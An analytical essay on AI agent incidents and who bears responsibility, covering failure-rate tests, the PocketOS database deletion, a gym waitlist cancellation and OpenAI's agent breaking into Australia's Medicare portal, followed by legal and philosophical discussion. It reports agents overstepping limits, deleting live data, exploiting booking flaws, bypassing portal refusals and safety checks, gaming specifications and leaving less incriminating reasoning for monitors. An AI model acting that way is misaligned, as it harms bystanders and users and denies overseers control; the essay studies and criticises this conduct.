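The researchers also tested the newer Opus 4.6 on 30 instructions, spanning several programs, that had led to some of the worst harms in Haiku. The automatic judge found harm in 70% of these searches, down from 90% for Opus 4.5. But it rated 7 of Opus 4.6's 30 results as critical, compared with 2 for Opus 4.5. This is consistent with Opus 4.6 causing harm less often but more severely, though the numbers are small and people checked its results less thoroughly.

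A more capable agent is not necessarily more likely to choose a harmful step. EvoCUA-32B performs about as well on OSWorld tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Operator, or better, but it did harm on 35.0% of the transferred instructions, compared with 41.0% for Sonnet and 48.7% for Operator. Training strongly affects how often an agent sets out to do something harmful, and developers now train agents not to.

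### Are the rates falling?

Failure rates have fallen a long way on the companies' own tests. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Mythos Preview takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask. The model took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that report, gives the combined failure rate as 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Another model simulated the results of every command, so the test shows what the agent tries to do in a written scenario and may miss what would happen on a real server.

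OpenAI found a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion to see whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the public version's safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

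The improvement has not been steady. Mythos 5, released in June, behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic reported that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Studies of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware that these actions were transgressive when it took them. If so, a better understanding of the task would not have prevented them.

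A lower rate does not guarantee fewer incidents, either. Anthropic saw more incidents with Mythos Preview even though the model's rate of reckless tool use had fallen. The company attributed the increase mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in early versions.

In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer finds it puzzling that Anthropic called Claude Mythos both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment risk. Comparing expected damage resolves most of the puzzle. If a new model does harm a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected damage per task doubles.

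Blunders and deliberate harm may also become harder to tell apart. Jones and colleagues rely on the agent's written reasoning to distinguish them, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### From test rates to real-world rates

The share of real tasks that end in harm depends on how often people give each instruction and how often that instruction leads to harm:

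real-world rate = Σᵢ P(instructionᵢ) × P(harm | instructionᵢ)

The rewording search looks for instructions with a high second term but doesn't estimate the first. Suppose users make ten million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is as risky as the instructions that made Haiku do harm in 57.6% of repeat runs. Those risky requests alone would cause about 576 harmful runs a day. If only one request in a million were that risky, they would cause about six. Nobody has measured how common such requests are, so the 72.5% in the table doesn't show whether such harm is common.

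This kind of search is still useful because it shows that a failure is possible and what it looks like. Anthropic also looks for failures in simulated workplaces, and it describes its case studies as anchor points. Once researchers have a concrete example of an agent altering records, others can measure how often agents do it.

Monitoring real use comes closer to measuring how often agents act unsafely in practice. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In fewer than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, the model planned to start other agents with their permission checks switched off.

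At ten million tasks a day, a rate of 1 incident in 100,000 tasks means 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. An older agent that failed in 1% of tasks but handled only 10,000 a day would also cause 100 incidents a day. The thousandfold improvement in the rate would only cancel out the thousandfold increase in use.

Anthropic's percentages are rates per completion, not per task. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take dozens. If each task took 50 responses, and each response carried a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, about 5,000 tasks a day would be affected. But the published figures are upper limits, and an automatic check blocked several of the commands before they ran. Many of the remaining incidents would do little or no damage. Anthropic's employees may also give the model different work than the public does, and the monitoring may miss cases.

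Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for break-ins to real outside systems and found three, or about one in 47,000. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Because the tests measured hacking skill, the rate is weak evidence about agents that edit spreadsheets.

An agent that passes every test could still cause many incidents at this scale. If it does no harm in n independent runs, the highest plausible rate of harm, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n by a standard rule of thumb. A thousand harmless runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 incidents a day if the agent carries out ten million tasks a day. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless runs on tasks that resemble the ones people give the agent.

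## A deleted database and a gym waiting list

In April 2026 two people gave everyday jobs to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. One agent deleted a small company's live database. The other cancelled a stranger's place on the waiting list for a gym class. Neither user had asked for these actions, and no researcher had reworded the requests to cause them.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, a Friday, its founder had an agent doing routine work in a staging environment, which is a test copy of a company's systems. The agent ran inside Cursor, a popular coding tool. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it went wrong in four steps:

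1. The agent found that some login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It used an access key that Crane had created for an unrelated job. He says he did not know that the key could also delete data.
4. The volume held the live database. Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation, along with the backups stored in the same volume. This took nine seconds.

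The newest backup PocketOS held elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

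Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive actions. This reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence about what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain an action writes an explanation that fits the conversation, but that explanation may not match the process that led to the action.

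When Crane published his account, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and he had already contacted lawyers. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour from separate disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The article also says a three-month gap remained. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The claim of a gap probably comes from Crane's first account, which he wrote when he had only the old backup.

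Railway already delayed deletions requested through its website by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. Deletions requested directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software requests, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so if the delay had applied, he could probably have undone the deletion that afternoon. But a company that had closed for the weekend would have found out on Monday, after the 48 hours had run out.

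### The waiting list

The gym incident became public in August 2026, when Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins reported it for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The user, whom the ABC called Andrew, lives in Melbourne and works for a company that sells AI products. He was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets people send tasks to an agent through WhatsApp.

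Andrew first asked the agent to book him into a popular morning class. It reported that it had booked him in months ahead, further than the gym's rules allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether he could move up. The agent used a flaw in the booking software to cancel the place of the person at the top of the list. It then told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. (IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* wrongly has him taking first place.)

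Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not. The stranger would have to rejoin the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. He then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told the stranger.

The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued a statement linking the incident to specification gaming (ASD, 2026). Specification gaming occurs when an agent meets an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. Here the agent barely met the objective, since Andrew still had two people ahead of him.

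The database agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting. The gym agent knew the place belonged to somebody else, although it described the cancellation as a test and may not have expected it to work. Better information about Railway's systems would probably have saved the database, but the stranger would still have lost the place.

The two harms also fell on different people. PocketOS lost its own data, and it had chosen the agent, the tool and the host. The stranger who lost a place on the gym waiting list had not agreed to anything. The contrast is imperfect, because the rental companies and their drivers had not chosen the agent either. But the rental companies had a contract with PocketOS and knew whom to call, whereas the stranger may still not know why the place disappeared.

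Adding up gains and losses can miss this kind of wrong. Suppose the stranger was first on a list of ten people and rejoined at the back. The stranger lost nine places and the other nine people each gained one, so the total change is zero. A more careful count would give extra weight to places near the top, but it would still leave out that the agent had no right to give away the stranger's place.

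### Many hands

Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the booking software company all contributed to the stranger's loss. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name *problem of many hands* to a similar difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held that individuals are responsible if they helped to cause the outcome and did not act out of ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group.

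The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When a system fails, each team that wrote part of it can blame the others. She added that people accept bugs as inevitable and use the computer as a scapegoat, while software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. Railway does some of this scapegoating in the title of its post, which blames "your AI", but admits in the text that its procedure for creating keys steered customers towards keys with too much access.

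Thompson's approach requires knowing what each party could have foreseen. Anthropic presented Opus 4.6 as a model for agents and listed agentic tasks among the model's strengths in its system card. In February 2026, before either incident, the company also published a report on the model's risks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model sent emails and took risky actions in coding tasks without permission. OpenClaw's developers had warnings too, because users had begun to report agents deleting code and emails, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*.

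| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Crane, the user at PocketOS | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups | Kept a recent backup elsewhere, and kept the key out of the agent's reach |
| Cursor, the tool maker | By Crane's account, its agents had already ignored users' orders to stop | Blocked deletions until a person approved them |
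| Railway, the service provider | Agents were using its service, and only its website delayed deletions | Delayed all deletions |
| Andrew, the gym user | The agent had just got round the gym's booking limit | Told it to ask before doing anything that affected other people |
| OpenClaw's developers, the tool makers | Users had reported destructive agents | Made the agent ask for approval by default |
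| The booking software company, the service provider | Its system did not enforce the limits that the website displayed | Checked that customers could change only their own bookings |
| Anthropic, the model developer in both cases | Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission | Trained the model further against this, or warned operators more forcefully |

At PocketOS, several of these measures would each have prevented most of the loss. If Railway had delayed the deletion, Crane could have recovered his data, and if Crane had kept a recent backup elsewhere, he could have restored nearly all of it himself. It is therefore a mistake to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Crane was unwise to rely on a three-month-old backup, even though Railway was careless.

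Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a key's access. Crane wrote that every Railway key in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create narrower keys, but admitted that the process for creating a key did not make that option obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane could have picked a safer key. But a designer who makes the dangerous option the easiest one shares responsibility when customers pick it.

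Andrew's question was innocent, and most people would consider a booking safe, so ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would probably not have stopped him. But before he asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him it had booked classes the gym did not allow. An employer who heard this from an assistant would probably raise it before giving the assistant another task. Andrew told the ABC he "didn't beat myself up about it", but took the incident as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

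Anthropic was further from these events and could not see how Railway stored backups or whether a gym checked its cancellations. But it knew how its model tended to behave, from the work behind its February report and from its test with half-finished tasks. Because so many people used the model, Anthropic had good reason to expect that some would lose data, though it could not have known which ones. It also had some control over where the model ran. In April, according to The Indian Express, it stopped subscribers from using their accounts directly with outside tools such as OpenClaw, though there were still other ways to use the model with them.

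Sometimes the most useful safeguard comes from a party other than the one most to blame. When Railway delays deletions, it protects its customers from mistakes by any company's agents and by tired employees. If Anthropic trains its model to ask before deleting anything, it protects people on thousands of services that have no such delay. A court would use the legal standard of care to decide whether either company was careless for not acting sooner.

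### Whom people blame

In March 2026, a month before these incidents, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado) reported experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases. Volunteers from the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without the AI, and how likely without the user.

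In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. This resembles the gym case, where the user also set a harmless goal and the agent chose the means. Participants gave the AI an average of 80.4 for causing the loss and the user 42.2. For blame, the AI averaged 78.4 and the user 45. When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned intention and foresight (26% of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%).

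The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what. The effect size in the table is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Who chose the goal and the method | Causation: AI / user | Effect size | Blame: AI / user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
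| The user chose both | 62.2 / 82.0 | 0.52 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 79.5 / 50.9 | 0.69 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 / 48.0 | 0.58 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 0.44 |

Participants blame the user 37 points less when the AI, not the user, decides to hack, but hardly any less than that when the AI also chooses the goal. They seem to hold people partly responsible simply for using a system that went on to do harm. Their blame ratings also add up to well over 100, so they do not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide.

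In later experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants saw the human as the greater cause when the human and the AI swapped roles, even if both had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause despite its distance from the harm. They also rated the user as less of a cause, but didn't lower their rating of the AI. Public attention to Anthropic might therefore make people judge Andrew more gently without changing their view of the agent.

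Another experiment split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool, and participants considered the tool the greater cause. If people judged real cases the same way, they would hold Cursor and OpenClaw more responsible than Claude. That could be a mistake, because the model usually chooses the steps.

These experiments show how people judge, not how they should. The participants also had an easier job than a court, since the story specified exactly what each party had done. Blame ratings may have been higher because stealing from bank accounts is much worse than cancelling a place in a class. The results still matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

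### The responsibility gap

Participants put most of the blame for the hacking on the one party that cannot pay compensation or go to prison. This worry is older than language models. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn from experience would leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
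2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
3. So when such a machine does harm in a way they could not have predicted, neither of them is responsible for it.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Recent incidents fit his description fairly well. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens in which people set the goal and the agents improvised the means. Australian criminal law may contain a gap of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that three offences could cover what happened at the gym, but each requires proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked a question, though he might have committed a crime if he had knowingly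 cancelled the stranger's place himself. No one has reported any charges.

The weak point in the argument is its use of "predict". Anthropic, Cursor and Railway could all have predicted that some agent would sooner or later delete something important, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent would delete this particular volume on this particular Friday. In ordinary life, that is enough for responsibility. If someone lets an untrained dog loose in a field of sheep and it bites one, the owner is at fault without having known which sheep it would bite.

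Peter Königs (2022) makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*. He challenges those who believe in the gap to specify when it arises, which he thinks is much less clear than they suppose. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle new kinds of machine.

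A gap could still arise if everyone had been careful. Suppose Crane had kept good backups and used a key with narrow permissions, Railway had delayed deletions, Anthropic had tested the model on hundreds of thousands of similar tasks, and the agent had still destroyed the data. Then no one might be to blame. No one is to blame when a healthy tree falls on a parked car either, and few people consider that a serious problem for morality.

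Unlike the tree, the agent did something that would have been wrong if a person had done it, so people look for a culprit. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable target. The high blame ratings for the AI in Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that this desire is real. The desire is also a reason for caution, since people who want a culprit may settle on whichever human was closest to the incident.

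Königs also asks why a gap would matter. The practical fear is that companies will take less care if nobody has to answer for the harm. He does not find this persuasive. A familiar solution to part of the problem is a law or contract that settles in advance who pays, whether or not anyone is at fault. The booking company could have offered the stranger a free class without anyone first deciding whether Andrew, Anthropic or the company itself deserved the blame.

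These replies refute the idea that agents leave nobody responsible in cases like these two, because many of the people involved knew enough to be held responsible. They are less effective against the narrower claim that some harm will remain even after everyone has taken reasonable care, and that compensating victims for it does not give them everything they are owed.

### Regret without fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case of this kind in *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the death, but the driver feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, which they cannot feel because they didn't do it. Others will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on.

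Agent-regret differs from guilt, which requires a fault, and from a bystander's sadness, which requires no connection to the event. It also gives the driver a reason to act. He may want to visit the family or do something for them, even if an insurance company has already paid.

A developer is less directly involved than the driver, since no one at Anthropic cancelled the stranger's place. Trystan Goetze addresses such cases with the idea of *moral entanglement*, a connection to something done by another agent or process that is close enough to make taking responsibility appropriate. Parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologise and pay for it, even if they were watching the child as carefully as anyone could. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that computing professionals are similarly entangled with the autonomous systems they build, so they should take responsibility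 for the harm those systems do even when they are not to blame.

In earlier work, Goetze separates three things people mean by "taking responsibility": accepting fault, taking on an obligation, and fulfilling it. A developer can do the last two without the first. After the gym incident, Anthropic could have helped find the stranger, explained what had happened, and used the case to train later models, all without admitting negligence.

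One objection is that regret is easy to express. The gym agent apologised immediately, writing "Sorry about that — I should have been more careful", but the stranger was no better off. A company's press office can write a sentence like that almost as easily. This is a good objection to regret that leads to no action, which is why the obligations matter more than the feeling. Andrew's report to the software company did more good than the apology, though it helped future customers and not the person who had lost the place.

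Scale is a harder problem. A lorry driver may have one such accident in a lifetime, but a widely used model could harm many people every day. No engineer can respond to each harm as the driver does, and one who tried would soon stop feeling anything. For a large developer, entanglement has to mean standing arrangements, such as an address where strangers can report harm, staff who investigate, and money set aside to put things right. The developer would also learn through these arrangements about harms that no user reports.

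Talk of entanglement could also let a careless developer off too lightly. A driver who knew his brakes were worn should feel guilty, and it would be evasive of him to speak only of regret. Anthropic had published evidence that Opus 4.6 acted without permission, so at least part of the company's responsibility may be ordinary. It has said little about either incident. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor by the time PocketOS got its data back, and Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the gym. If Goetze is right, a developer owes some response to the people its model harms, even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

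## OpenAI's research agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The PocketOS and gym incidents had each involved four parties who could blame one another, but here OpenAI filled most of those roles. It had built the model, chosen the task and set the agent to work, so it was fairly clear that it should answer for the intrusion, though much less clear which law it had broken, if any.

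### From June to September

During training, OpenAI gives its models research questions like those a user might ask, and the models are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model that worked on it was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the full set of safeguards used in OpenAI's public products.

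The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around this. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Reports give two dates for the incident because it happened early in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was 18 June in California.

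Nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion for almost eight weeks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching its records for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later, and Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September. On 28 September OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

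During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw in the government server could have used it. It was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September, and OpenAI had known about it for at least four weeks before the people who could fix it did.

### What the agents reached

In its first email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (login details). But according to IT-Online, the fuller statement OpenAI published later that month listed credentials and aggregate statistics among the things the model had retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The difference matters because an agency that relied on the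 first email would have had no reason to change its passwords.

Reports also disagree about how many government sites were involved. Albanese named the Medicare portal and three other sites, and OpenAI's apology covered the same four. A few days later OpenAI disclosed a fifth, run by the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* calls this the second hack, apparently because it leaves out the three less serious cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth site but does not name it.

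| Body | What OpenAI's agents obtained | Did they exceed their authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Internal files, credentials, and public and non-public statistics | Yes |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | Unpublished summary statistics on fires | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | System settings and aggregate survey results | Unclear, because it depends on the agency's own access policy |
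| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and activity logs | Unclear, because a public tool supplied them |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to be public | They tried to get past access controls but failed |

Five is therefore the best-supported count, and in two of the five cases the agents clearly obtained material they should not have had.

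Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the contacts with the last three bodies as "entirely normal". That is hard to accept for the Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*, the Australian broadcaster ABC found that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different tactics to reach the institute's data. Such persistent attempts are not normal, even if the agents obtained only public information.

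### An offence that requires intent

The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that one relevant federal offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, though he could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. A prosecutor has to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI had the intent and knowledge, but OpenAI had only asked about skin medicines. Hattie thought proving this would be very difficult when an agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

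Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can also find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, made an argument that could support such a finding. She called it disingenuous to describe the behaviour as misaligned, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. But a company can train a model to keep going after a failed search without tolerating break-ins. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that managers had known about earlier break-ins and let them continue.

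Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI anyway. He said the company could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the model from the internet. If he is right, OpenAI was careless, but the offence requires more than that. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action.

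This problem is narrower than the responsibility gap Matthias described, because OpenAI controlled the model, the task and the safeguards. Parliament could solve much of the problem by creating a different offence.

### The duty to disclose

No Australian law seems to have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Under the country's data breach rules, an organisation has to report a breach only if it holds the personal information involved and the breach is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI did not hold the data, and nobody has found that the agent accessed personal information. The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had been looking for a standard to apply to "our voluntary actions".

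OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an incident in which its agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and that one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks but discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

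There is a good moral case for disclosure even where the law does not require it. A driver who skids on ice and knocks down a fence should tell the owner, even if the skid was not the driver's fault, because the owner may have animals in the field. OpenAI had a further reason to disclose the intrusion, because no one else knew about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia had not detected the intrusion, and that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

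The Medicare case gives little support for waiting to check the facts before warning an agency. OpenAI took four weeks, and its email still left out the credentials. A company might reasonably want to check first, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and test runs, and many mistaken warnings would waste agencies' time. But Kwon told the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). By then OpenAI had changed its practice, and had told NSW officials about the fire statistics within about 48 hours of learning of the incident.

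A company can disclose only what it has looked for and kept a record of. At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems. But Orr could not say whether customers had used the models to make such contact, Bot Mutiny reports, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy. A legal duty to report known incidents would not cover those a company missed because it kept no records, and it could even encourage companies to keep fewer records.

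### Australia's reforms

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. It also said it would legislate mandatory safety rules for companies that build the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the companies would have to do:

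- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt when the standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

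One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age reports that it would apply to a company that is responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits it if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

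Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence then made 46 recommendations in its final report, none of which changes the law by itself. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports, and evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". It also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory disclosures to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. Without such protection, a company that searches its records thoroughly could be worse off than one that does not search at all.

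A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August, about four weeks sooner. The flaw would still have gone unreported for the first eight weeks, because OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. Shortening that period requires monitoring, and OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once.

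Critics have raised several objections to these plans:

- Legal liability would not stop agents from "going rogue", according to Laura Ellis of the cybersecurity company Arctic Wolf, who sees this as at least as much an engineering problem as a legal one. But she accepts that liability can encourage testing, incident reports and investment in safeguards, which is most of what the government hopes to achieve.
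- The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the government will find people skilled enough to test advanced models and investigate incidents.
- The threat of prison could discourage AI executives from approving data centres in Australia, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. The government wants those data centres, partly because it expects more influence over companies that train models in the country.

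The main terms are also still undefined. The government has not said which companies count as "frontier", what counts as an incident or how fast "rapidly" is. It has also withheld the full review on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot check how far the agency's own security was to blame. (The committee's dissenting report, by Senator Pocock, argues for stronger protection of copyright holders.)

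### Foreseeable harm

The "reasonable steps" standard in the proposed offence resembles the one in *negligence*, the civil law of careless harm. A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, takes less care than a reasonable company would, and causes damage as a result. Under the NSW Civil Liability Act 2002, the risk must also have been "not insignificant" and *foreseeable*, meaning the company knew or ought to have known about it.

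The company does not have to foresee the exact course of events. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the judges held that the workers should have foreseen that a child might get burned.

By this standard, OpenAI could probably have foreseen in June 2026 that a capable agent with internet access might exceed its authority somewhere. Jones and colleagues had published their experiments in February, and an agent had deleted PocketOS's database in April. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have foreseen a break-in at an outside organisation, and the answer may depend on unpublished internal records. A company would have found it much harder to claim to be surprised after July. That month, the UK AI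 Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to compromise real people and organisations during hacking tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### The Hand test

A foreseeable risk does not oblige a company to take every possible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for which ones it owes in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed when

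B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. P × L is the expected loss, so the test applies expected-value reasoning to carelessness.

Suppose a company plans a training run in which agents use the live internet. There is a 5% chance that an agent will break into someone else's system, and a break-in costs the victim $2 million on average, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000. The company could instead give the agents stored copies of web pages, as OpenAI now does, but the delays and weaker training would cost it $200,000. On these numbers, the company is not obliged to take the precaution. If the average loss from a break-in were $10 million, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the company would be obliged to take it.

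Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. If stored pages cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, they reduce the expected loss by 0.04 × $10 million = $400,000, which is still more than they cost. If extra monitoring would then cost $50,000 and cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%, it would reduce the expected loss by only $20,000, so the company could leave it out without being negligent.

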